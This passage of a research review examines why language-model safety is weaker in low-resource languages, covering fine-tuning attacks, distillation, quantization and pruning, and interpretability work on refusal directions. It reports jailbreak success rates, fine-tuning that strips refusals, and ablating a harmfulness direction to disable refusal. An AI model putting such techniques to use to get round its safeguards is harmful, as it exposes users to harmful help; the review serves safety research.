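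The small changes in the other languages are less certain. A second judge's ratings agreed with the first's on Korean, but showed almost no change in Llama's Bengali answers and a slight improvement in Telugu. The second judge also rated only 14.7% of the original Llama's Swahili answers as unsafe, compared with 55.9% for the first. Given that gap, a rise of two or three points in Swahili is very weak evidence of a real change.

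Some developers teach a model a language it hardly knows. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on new or invented languages weakened safety even though all the examples were harmless. The review warns that adapting models to African languages could have the same effect unless developers also renew the safety training.

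### Safety machinery shared between languages

Harmful training examples have a clearer effect than harmless ones. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) studied two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful examples in one language made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests in all nine languages tested, while they kept their general knowledge.

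They also estimated which weights contributed most to the damage in each language. In Qwen2-7B, the sets of weights for two languages overlapped by 50% to 91%, while their overlap with the weights that mattered most for harmless instructions was 36% to 37%. Chance would give 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 67% to 99% between languages and 50% to 53% with harmless instructions. Some of the overlap between languages comes from the method, because the estimates for different languages start from the same weight changes. The comparison with harmless instructions is therefore more informative than the raw percentages.

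These results suggest that a model uses many of the same internal mechanisms to refuse in different languages. That would explain why refusals learned in English can carry over to other languages, and why damage to them can too. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore needs to screen their training data in every language, not just the ones that worry it most. The overlap with harmless instructions is also well above chance, which fits the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that safety and usefulness are entangled.

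Languages that share parts of a model can still respond differently to fine-tuning. In Qwen2-7B, the overlap with the other languages was lowest for Bengali and Arabic. In the tests with harmless examples, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on Hindi made it comply more in English and less in Hindi. Some of the decline in Hindi compliance may have occurred because the model's Hindi got worse, but a test in one language still can't replace a test in the other.

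If languages share the pathways a model uses for safety, strengthening those pathways should make the model safer in several languages at once. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded less often, on average, after training that targeted shared pathways than after several standard methods. On MultiJail, the attack success rate fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in one language outside the high-resource group and from 37.8% to 5.7% in another.

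### Whether English safety training is enough

The last column of Shin and Hwang's results table shows that the effect of English safety training on other languages can vary widely between models. The training made Llama safer in all four other languages. In Qwen, it cut unsafe answers in English from 21.9% to 1.9%, but did almost nothing in Bengali and Telugu and seemed to make answers in Swahili slightly less safe. Testing Qwen only in English would not have revealed how little the training helped in these three languages.

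*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* studies refusal training with RefusEU, a dataset covering 12 European languages. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. Direct preference optimization then makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had deliberately removed the ability to refuse, so that any refusals afterward would come mostly from the new training.

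The study used 2,889 examples per language for training and 1,400 for testing. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The study counts English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, though all of these have far more web text than Yoruba.

| Training languages | 8B, high | 8B, low | 70B, high | 70B, low |
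|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The study concludes that safety training in English alone is insufficient. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak still succeeded after English-only training, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all twelve languages.

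Training in all twelve languages also used twelve times as many examples as English-only training, which could account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Training in the six high-resource languages used six times as many examples, and 11.1% of harmful requests still succeeded in Slovenian.

The smaller model's results don't support the conclusion if only successful attacks are counted. Fewer attacks succeeded in the low-resource group after English-only training than after training in all twelve languages. In separate runs with equal numbers of examples, 6.2% of attacks in Latvian succeeded after English training, compared with 8.1% after Latvian training. After Latvian training, 35.0% of attacks in English succeeded. So in this model, safety training in English transferred very well to the other languages.

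But English-only training also made the 8-billion-parameter model much less likely to answer in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language is still safe, but a Czech speaker may not be able to read it. The larger model kept answering in the user's language however it was trained.

All this training restored refusals that the models had once learned, and their internal mechanism for refusing in Slovenian may have partly survived. Teaching a model to refuse in a language where it never has could be harder. Every preferred answer in the dataset was a refusal, and the main measures didn't include how often the models refused harmless requests. Exam scores hardly changed, which rules out a general collapse but doesn't show how the models respond to innocent questions about topics such as medicines or locks.

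### Copying a safer model's answers

Another way to add safety is to train a model on the answers of a safer one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages. They used LoRA to train three open models on these responses, then tested them on MultiJail, which includes Swahili and Javanese, two languages missing from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the requests. These are the rates for the three students:

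| Model | Before | After copying all responses | After copying only simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Copying all the responses made Gemma far less safe and Qwen slightly less safe, and repeated runs confirmed both results. Llama's increase in unsafe answers could have been due to chance, although it gave fewer safe answers and more nonsensical ones.

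The students were trained on o1-mini's responses, only 57.2% of which a model judge classified as simple refusals. Another 33.1% were what the researchers call boundary responses, such as careful discussions of controversial history or of an unsafe role-play. A small model may learn from these to engage with dangerous topics but not learn the care that made the originals safe. When the researchers removed the boundary responses from the training data, Qwen and Llama became safer than they had been before fine-tuning, and Gemma's safety fell by less than half as much as it had with those responses included.

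The choice of training responses determined whether two of the three models got better or worse, so the study's title is too pessimistic about distillation itself. But models trained only on refusals may also refuse harmless requests, although they weren't refusing everything, since they still solved most of the math problems they had solved before. All three students lost math ability, with or without the boundary responses. Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6% with all the responses and to 61.5% with only the refusals.

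The loss of safety wasn't consistently larger in low-resource languages. In Gemma, unsafe answers rose by 18.1 points in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and by 14.0 in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, but the low-resource rate grew by a smaller factor. In Qwen, unsafe answers rose more in the low-resource group by either measure (6.1 points against 1.7). Part of Qwen's increase came from better language skills, which made it more capable of giving harmful help. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Afterward, fewer were invalid and more were unsafe.

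Neither LoRA nor small model size fully explains the harm. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma-2-2B's weights at a tenth of the learning rate, 19.8% of its answers were still unsafe. Lower learning rates with LoRA didn't improve safety overall either. Among larger models, unsafe answers rose by 8.4 points in Llama-2-13B and 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B, but by only 0.9 in Qwen3-14B.

Other forms of distillation may work better. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learns from its own behavior instead of another model's. Training on four of the ten languages tested also improved safety in low-resource languages left out of the training, while other methods still left Swahili and Javanese poorly protected. However, the study counts invalid answers as successful attacks, so some of the gains in low-resource languages may come from models writing more intelligible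 answers, the same change that made Qwen3-8B look less safe in Swahili.

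## Does the amount of training data explain the differences?

Languages with little training text often lose more quality than English when developers compress a model. But these languages also tend to have less familiar scripts, worse translations and fewer safety examples, and any of these could explain the difference. There are theoretical reasons to think that scarcity itself is a cause, and the evidence for this is much stronger for quality than for refusal.

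### Why rare patterns might break first

A model has a limited number of weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the total error over all its text. Common patterns produce many adjustments, so the model may store them in several overlapping ways, while rare patterns produce few and may depend on a handful of weights or on small differences between weights. If so, rounding or removing weights should destroy rare patterns first.

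*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives part of this argument a mathematical basis. The theory treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few are common, and a long tail are rare. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. The learning algorithm can't distinguish a single example that is an outlier from one whose subpopulation makes up about one in every n cases. To label later examples from such subpopulations correctly, it has to memorize both kinds. Feldman counts an example as memorized if the model labels it correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have without it.

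The theorem puts a price on failing to memorize:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

The value of τ depends on how common the subpopulations are. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples then appear only once, and a learner that fits none of them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner. The extra errors fall on rare groups, and Feldman lists compression as one of the limits on memorization that could cause them.

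However, the theorem concerns what a model must store during training. It doesn't cover the effect of rounding the weights afterward, and it applies only to classification labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far results of this kind extend to more typical datasets.

A whole language isn't a rare example in Feldman's sense either. If Yoruba makes up 0.001% of 10 trillion words, the training data contains 100 million words of Yoruba, and everyday grammar will appear in them often. Technical words, particular facts and harmful requests may be rare. The theory therefore predicts uneven damage within Yoruba as well as more damage in Yoruba than in English.

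### Pruned image models and rare English words

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), is the usual experimental source for the theory. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But in 637 classes the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains. With 8-bit quantization there were 119 such classes. Chance would produce about 50 at the 5% threshold they used, so the effect of quantization was real but much smaller.

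The images affected by pruning had more in common than rarity. Hooker and colleagues identified images that pruned models usually labeled differently from unpruned ones. Unpruned models got only 39.8% of these right. People who looked at a sample judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and that 44% required telling apart very similar categories, also compared with 9%. Most ImageNet classes also have similar numbers of training images, so class size can't explain much of the difference between classes. Pruning may damage performance on whatever is difficult for the model, and rarity is just one source of difficulty. In language models, von Rad and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score after Wanda pruning but only 40% of its reasoning score, and reasoning is not obviously rarer than facts in training data.

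Testing within English avoids differences in script and translation. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 models to define 429 rare English words. When compressed to about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion weights gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before compression. Among the rare words, the loss grew with rarity in six of seven such models. At 3 bits, the smallest model lost 47% of its correct definitions of rare words and 3% of its correct definitions of common words. The theory predicts this pattern, but most models with 3 billion weights or more lost at most 14%, even at 2.6 bits, and the most common 4-bit format did no significant damage to any model with at least a billion weights.

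Larger models have also produced the opposite result. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion weights with 11 methods and asked them questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Compression usually reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. After light layer pruning, 19% of previously correct answers about obscure subjects became wrong, compared with 38% to 40% for better-known subjects.

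One possible reason is that a model answers some questions about obscure people by guessing, for example by inferring a nationality from a surname, and compression may leave that ability intact. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that compression always removes rare knowledge first. A shortage of capacity is not a full explanation either, because pruning widened the gap between groups of speakers at least as much in large Whisper models as in the smallest one.

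### Two correlations with opposite signs

The most direct evidence on languages comes from Marchisio and colleagues, who compared each language's loss with its amount of text in mC4, a public multilingual web collection. These are the figures for their 103-billion-weight model at 4 bits, averaged over knowledge, translation and answering in the right language:

| Language | Text in mC4 (GB) | Change, one step per column | Change, group-wise scaling |
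|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 433 | +0.1% | −0.4% |
| German | 347 | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| French | 318 | −0.8% | +0.1% |
| Japanese | 164 | −1.4% | −0.4% |
| Italian | 162 | −1.2% | −0.4% |
| Portuguese | 146 | −0.8% | −1.2% |
| Arabic | 57 | −1.0% | −0.8% |
| Chinese | 39 | −2.3% | −0.9% |
| Korean | 26 | −2.9% | −0.6% |

Corpus size explains 63% of the variation between languages with the simplest 4-bit method and 24% at 8 bits. With only nine languages, a relationship as strong as the 8-bit one would arise by chance almost one time in five, compared with about one time in a hundred for the 4-bit one. There was also very little variation to explain at 8 bits, where no language lost more than 0.4%. With group-wise scaling, corpus size explains roughly 40% of the variation, based on the figures in the table, and Portuguese rather than Korean has the largest loss.

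Cohere hasn't released its models' training mixture, so mC4 stands in for the amount of text in each language, perhaps poorly. It contains less Chinese than Arabic, which may well not be true of Cohere's training data, and Chinese is one of the two languages with by far the largest losses. All nine languages are also fairly well resourced, so a trend between 26 and 433 gigabytes may not extend to languages with less text, such as Igbo.

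Zeng and colleagues could use each language's actual share of the training data, because BLOOM's training mix is public. Pruning the model with English calibration text generally raised perplexity more in languages with a smaller share. But the rise was especially large in Marathi and Gujarati, which have more BLOOM training text than Swahili, Yoruba or Igbo.

Their argument about training, taken a step further, can account for such exceptions. At the lowest point of the total error, the slopes for the different languages cancel out once each is multiplied by its share of the text:

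p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ = 0

When training has minimized a model's average error over all its text, a small change to a weight can still raise the error in one language and lower it in another. If two languages make up 99% and 1% of the text, the smaller one's error changes 99 times as steeply, in the opposite direction. A small change to the weight then has a large effect on the smaller language, but the effect may be good or bad, which suggests larger swings in small languages rather than consistently larger losses. This fits the finding by Ogueji and colleagues that moderate pruning improved most of their 40 languages, including the ones with the least data. It is a rough guide at best, because real models stop training before they reach that minimum, and heavy compression moves weights too far for slopes alone to predict the result.

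In two of six models, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal more in better-resourced languages. Hawkins and colleagues ranked their nine tuning languages on the 0-to-5 resource scale of Joshi and colleagues, then compared the ranking with the factor by which fine-tuning increased each model's compliance with harmful requests in the tuning language. The rank correlation was 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.70 for Gemma-3-1B. In the other four models it was between 0.23 and 0.62 and not significant. When the requests were in English, none of the six correlations was significant.

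This is weak evidence that having more data makes refusal more fragile. The study ran twelve such tests, and the smallest p-value (0.005) just misses the significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. The nine languages fall into only four levels of the scale, and Irish, the only language at the lowest level, also had by far the worst training examples. But the results don't support the idea that scarce data makes refusal more fragile. Similarly, Shin and Hwang found that ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B did far more harm in Korean than in Bengali or Telugu. A model that handles a language well has more refusals to lose, and is also better able to give a harmful answer once it stops refusing.

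### Other causes that accompany scarce data

**Script.** In the tests by Marchisio and colleagues, languages in non-Latin scripts lost more on average, but most of that gap comes from Korean and Chinese, which also have the least text in mC4. Japanese and Italian have very different scripts but almost equal amounts of text, and they lost 1.4% and 1.2% with the simplest 4-bit method. Arabic, with about a third as much text as either, lost 1.0%. Script by itself seems to matter little in this small sample.

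Many models use tokenizers that start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge frequent sequences into tokens. An English letter takes one byte and a Burmese character takes three, so the six-character Burmese word for hospital, ဆေးရုံ, takes 18 bytes. A tokenizer that had learned no merges for Burmese would split it into 18 tokens, while "hospital" would usually be a single token. Real tokenizers mostly do better than this. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which users of non-Latin scripts paid up to 5.6 times as much for equivalent exchanges because their text took more tokens.

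A compressed model has more chances to go wrong when a word is split into more tokens. Splitting also distorts comparisons of perplexity, which is an average per token. If perplexity rises by 10%, a one-token word becomes 1.1 times harder to predict, but a five-token word becomes 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, times harder. It is less clear whether splitting makes knowledge itself more fragile. Singh and colleagues found almost no relationship between the size of a model's token vocabulary and its loss of rare English words. Two Qwen2.5 models have the same vocabulary, but the one with 1.5 billion weights lost 67% of its definitions, while the one with 7 billion lost 4%. Vocabulary size is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in English, but English words rarely split into anything close to 18 pieces.

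Zeng and colleagues measured the similarity between two languages by the angle between their patterns of activity inside BLOOM. Tamil was closest to the other languages, at an average of about 7 degrees, and Urdu was farthest, at about 15. Compressing the model with only Tamil calibration text did less damage to other languages than using only Urdu. A language's share of the training data also mattered. Traditional and simplified Chinese are close on this measure, but BLOOM saw far less traditional Chinese, and compression hurt its performance in traditional Chinese more. This comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of the amount of training text, although the tokenizer may also split traditional characters into more pieces.

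The calibration text can have a large effect even when the training data stays the same. When Kurz and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama 3 8B, Arabic perplexity was 39.1 after calibration in English, 29.3 after Russian and 26.3 after Arabic. English perplexity was 14.5 whether they calibrated in English or German. Researchers who calibrate only in English could easily mistake this effect for fragility caused by scarce training data. The risk depends on the compression method. Chimoto and colleagues found GPTQ more sensitive to the calibration language than AWQ.

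**Translation quality.** The languages with the least training text also tend to get the worst machine translations, both in fine-tuning examples and in test questions. For instance, Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on poorly translated Irish examples, and the model may have learned too little from them for its refusals to change much.

**Safety examples.** A language can have plenty of ordinary text but hardly any examples of refusals. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 safety studies and found that 189 of them (91.3%) dealt only or mainly with English. They also report that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, pick the better answer only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages. This is no better than chance, so these scores are of little use for safety training in those languages.

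The first figure counts studies, not training examples, so it is only indirect evidence about what developers use. Lucas and colleagues go too far in concluding that safety training after pretraining is structurally ineffective in low-resource languages. English safety examples made Llama-3.1-8B considerably safer in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, though they did little for Qwen3-8B. Developers still need to know whether a language is short of text or of safety examples. More Yoruba web pages would help with a shortage of text, but if the shortage is of safety examples, they might only make the model better at giving harmful answers in Yoruba.

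### What the evidence supports

Languages with less training data probably lose more quality on average when a model is quantized to 4 bits or fewer, or heavily pruned without retraining. However, a language with less data does not always lose more, as a comparison of Arabic with Italian and Japanese shows. At 8 bits, the differences between languages are mostly too small to matter.

Even where the weak form holds, the amount of text may not be the direct cause. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports that the worse a model translated a language before quantization, the more its translation quality fell afterward. Scarce text can cause a poor starting score, but so can heavy token splitting or distance from the larger languages. The starting score is also the more practical warning sign, because a developer can measure it, whereas the language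 mix of the training data is usually secret.

Languages with little training data tend to start with a large gap in refusal, at least in small open models, but the amount of data doesn't reliably predict how much more is lost after fine-tuning or quantization. The strong form fails here too, because fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's safety far more in Korean than in languages with less text. The weak form has no good support. The fine-tuning results are some evidence against it, and the best multilingual study of quantization covered no low-resource languages. A small added loss may also occur only because the model already refused too rarely to lose much more. In that case, it wouldn't show that the model is safe in that language.

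### An experiment that could settle it

Comparing existing languages cannot fully separate these causes, because languages such as Yoruba and German differ in more than their amount of training data. A developer training a model from scratch can come closer by changing the amount of data in one language and keeping everything else as similar as possible.

Researchers already control training data in this way for other purposes. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes training runs on English and Arabic in which a fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes an experiment that paired English with each of eight other languages and held constant either the amount of English training or the total amount of training. Neither experiment tested how well the models withstood compression or fine-tuning,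 and no experiment that did so had been found by early December 2026.

Researchers could test the effect of the amount of training data with an artificial twin of English, made by replacing every token with a new one. The twin would have the same grammar, subject matter and number of tokens per word as English, but the model would have to learn its words separately. Researchers could then train models in which the twin made up 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the text, while keeping the amount of English constant. To separate the effect of text from that of safety examples, they could combine each share with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 refusals in the twin. Using three random seeds for each of the 16 combinations would require 48 models. All of them would need the same learning rate schedule, because *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that the learning rate affects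 how much quantization degrades a model.

The researchers would next round every model's weights to 4 bits and to 3 bits without calibration text, and separately fine-tune each model on the same harmless examples. They would test comprehension, refusal of harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, in English and in the twin. Since the rarer twins would start with lower scores, the fairest comparison would use questions and requests that a model handled by the same margin in both languages before rounding or fine-tuning. If the twin still lost more, and lost most where its share of the training text was smallest, scarcity itself would explain the difference. If the losses were equal, the low starting score would be the better explanation. If the number of refusal examples in the twin predicted the loss of safety but its share of the text did not, developers would know to collect more refusal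 examples rather than more text in general.

The twin would probably be easier to learn than Yoruba because its structure matches English exactly, so the experiment might underestimate the harm. Some models in the English–Arabic runs also have only 360 million weights, which may be too few for reliable refusals, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) warns that tolerance of compression at one model size is not good evidence of tolerance at another. A second set of runs could use real languages and models with a few billion weights, with the German training text cut to the amount available in Yoruba. If the reduced German broke as easily as Yoruba does, the shortage of text would be enough to explain the damage. If it broke less easily, the next things to test would be Yoruba's greater distance from English and the splitting of its words.

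## How refusal fails inside the model

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Khmer may not have detected the harm in the Khmer request, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The first failure probably requires more training in Khmer, while the second might need only a small adjustment. The answer alone doesn't show which failure occurred, so researchers examine the model's activations as it processes a prompt.

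### A direction for harmfulness

At any one layer, the activations for a token are a list of a few thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Aziz and colleagues recorded this point, h(x), at the last token of each prompt x. They averaged the points for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, subtracted one average from the other and divided the result by its length:

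v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

This is the harmfulness direction. A prompt's harmfulness score is its projection on that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

In two dimensions, suppose harmful prompts average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. This is closer to the harmless average's score of 1.4 than to the harmful average's 6.4, so the prompt looks harmless.

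A direction can separate two groups of prompts even if the model doesn't use it, so Aziz and colleagues tested this one by removing its component from the activations at a middle layer. Qwen2.5-7B then refused almost no harmful requests in high-resource languages, while Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B each refused fewer than 15%. The models therefore seem to rely on something along this direction when they refuse.

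### Scores in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues calculated the direction from ten high-resource languages, then used it to score prompts in all 23 languages they studied. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

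The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If three harmful prompts score 5, 4 and 2 and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A model that refuses everything above 3.5 would refuse two of the harmful prompts. If every score drops by 2, the AUC is still 0.89, but the model refuses nothing.

Something like this seems to happen in low-resource languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including several where the models refused few harmful requests. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. Adding the harmfulness direction to Qwen's activations made the model refuse more harmful requests in these languages. Reaching the highest refusal rate required a larger addition than in high-resource languages.

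Recognition can still be poor at an AUC of 0.85. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, their averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly refused 2% of harmless prompts would then catch only 28% of harmful ones, compared with 89% at an AUC of 0.99. The paper's title describes the failures as failures of action, "not representation", which is too strong. The claim in the text, that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of them, is safer.

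The choice of prompts may also have raised the AUC. The harmful prompts came from collections of requests for help with crimes and other abuses, and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions. A model that recognized only a few alarming words in Amharic could separate many of the harmful prompts from the harmless ones without understanding what the user wanted.

### Evidence for weak recognition

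Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the opposing explanation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found that the directions separating harmful from harmless prompts were roughly parallel across languages, so a direction learned in one language also worked in others. But outside English, the two groups of prompts lay closer together. On this view, a model fails to refuse because it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones clearly enough.

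They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is its average distance from other prompts in its own group, and b is its average distance from prompts in the other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all prompts, and higher values mean clearer separation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German.

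Yoruba is an exception. Its score of 0.32 was higher than German's, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful prompts were tightly bunched, which inflated the Yoruba score. Even so, the score predicts refusal poorly in this model.

A low silhouette score is also compatible with a high AUC, because two groups can overlap in most dimensions and still be easy to separate along one. The silhouette score uses distances in every dimension, including ones that reflect a prompt's topic or length, while the harmfulness score uses only one direction.

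Another experiment by Wang and colleagues fits the idea that models can detect harmful requests without refusing them. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmful prompts it had answered from its average activations on those it had refused. Adding this difference to the activations for the answered prompts made the model refuse nearly all of them. One fixed shift would be unlikely to do this if the model had no usable information about the requests.

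Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the work to Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. In Qwen2.5-14B, poor separation and poor refusal mostly went together:

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
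| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Adding the English direction cut the model's rate of not refusing harmful requests to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. This could mean that the model didn't detect the harm in the remaining requests. However, the study seems to have added the direction at only one strength, and Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages needed a higher strength.

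Ivanova measured the silhouette scores at layer 30, where the English direction worked best. The Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25. Measuring only at layer 30 could therefore make both languages look more poorly separated than they are. The translations are also a weak point, because Ivanova checked them through related languages such as Russian, Turkish and Persian, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

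Ifebi and colleagues used a harder test of recognition. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that had nearly the same wording, for example by replacing "inciting violence" with "encouraging peace". They then trained a separate classifier on the activations for each language and layer. The classifiers' AUC was at least 0.85 in the top three of their four resource tiers, even in languages where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu it fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models.

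They conclude that both kinds of failure occur. In their third tier, which includes Swahili and Hindi, the models register harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal. In the lowest tier, the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests breaks down. The Yoruba result seems to conflict with that of Aziz and colleagues, whose AUC was well above chance in every language. The matched prompts may explain the difference, since a few alarming words are a weaker clue to harm when the rest of the sentence is the same. Another possible explanation is that Aziz and colleagues used middle layers, where a model could register harm but lose the information in later layers.

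Oppong and colleagues report a much weaker signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English reappeared, along the same direction, in each of these languages. With literal translations at layer 16, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 published combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers also thought Llama refused best in Swahili.

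A negative share means harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. For Llama in Amharic the share was −7.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the AUC Aziz and colleagues found for the same model and language. The two studies used different layers and prompts, and Oppong and colleagues derived their direction from English alone. They also warn that Llama and the other models split Amharic into many tokens, which may distort the measurements.

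Oppong and colleagues also compared literal translations with culturally adapted versions layer by layer. The two produced very similar activations, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, but their scores along the English direction diverged in later layers. In Hausa and Twi, the literal version usually scored higher. In Amharic, the adapted version scored much higher in Qwen2.5. Results for Swahili varied by model and layer.

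They take the similarity as a sign that the models understood the requests but didn't connect them to refusal. That is possible, but the similarity is weak evidence of understanding. Both versions had much the same content, and the researchers compared both with the same harmless prompts, so the two would probably look alike even in a model that understood little of either.

Both failures probably occur, in proportions that depend on the model and the language. The evidence that models detect harmful requests without refusing them is good for languages such as Swahili, which the models handle moderately well, but much weaker for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik.

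### A toy model of the refusal threshold

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the same internal damage could affect languages differently. Suppose a model refuses any request whose harmfulness score passes a fixed threshold, and harmful requests in each language have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. Compression or fine-tuning then lowers every score by half a standard deviation.

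| Average score before the change | Refused before | Refused after | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above the threshold | 97.7% | 93.3% | −4.4 | −1.12 |
| 0.2 above | 57.9% | 38.2% | −19.7 | −0.80 |
| 1.5 below | 6.7% | 2.3% | −4.4 | −1.12 |

The middle language's refusal rate falls more than four times as much as the other two in percentage points, because many of its requests score just above the threshold, but it falls the least in log-odds. The internal damage was the same in all three languages, which neither measure shows. Converting each refusal rate back into a distance from the threshold would show it, because that distance falls by 0.5 in every row.

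Llama-3.1-8B's actual refusal rates are 92.7% in English, 38.6% in Swahili and 20.8% in Yoruba. From these starting points, the same shift would lower refusal by about 10 points in English, 17 in Swahili and 11 in Yoruba. A comparison of only English and Yoruba would show nearly equal drops and miss the larger one in Swahili.

Several observations fit the toy model:

- Harmful prompts in low-resource languages have lower scores and lower refusal rates, and raising the scores restores many refusals.
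- Ifebi and colleagues found few languages in which a model refused about half of the requests. A steady decline in scores would produce such a jump if most languages lie clearly on one side of the threshold.
- In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, harmful prompts that still went unrefused after their repair lay closer to the boundary between the two groups than those that the repair had fixed.

Lower scores should also make refusals of harmless requests rarer, but Aziz and colleagues found these refusals more common in low-resource languages. So either the scores of harmful and harmless requests also overlap more in these languages, or something other than the score causes some refusals.

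An equal shift in every language can't explain the clearest result on quantization either. Qwen2.5-7B lost safe answers under GPTQ in Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, and in the toy model those losses correspond to shifts of 0.23 standard deviations in Korean and 0.30 in Arabic. English would have lost about 6 points under a similar shift, but it lost almost nothing. So a thinner margin doesn't account for the larger losses in Korean and Arabic, and compression must have done more damage in those languages.

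The fine-tuning results fit the toy model less well. In Shin and Hwang's tests, ordinary fine-tuning harmed Qwen3-8B's safety far more in Korean than in Telugu, although the model had started out much safer in Korean. The toy model predicts the greatest sensitivity where about half of the answers are unsafe before fine-tuning, as they were in Telugu. The training data differed between the languages, so fine-tuning may have shifted the scores by very different amounts.

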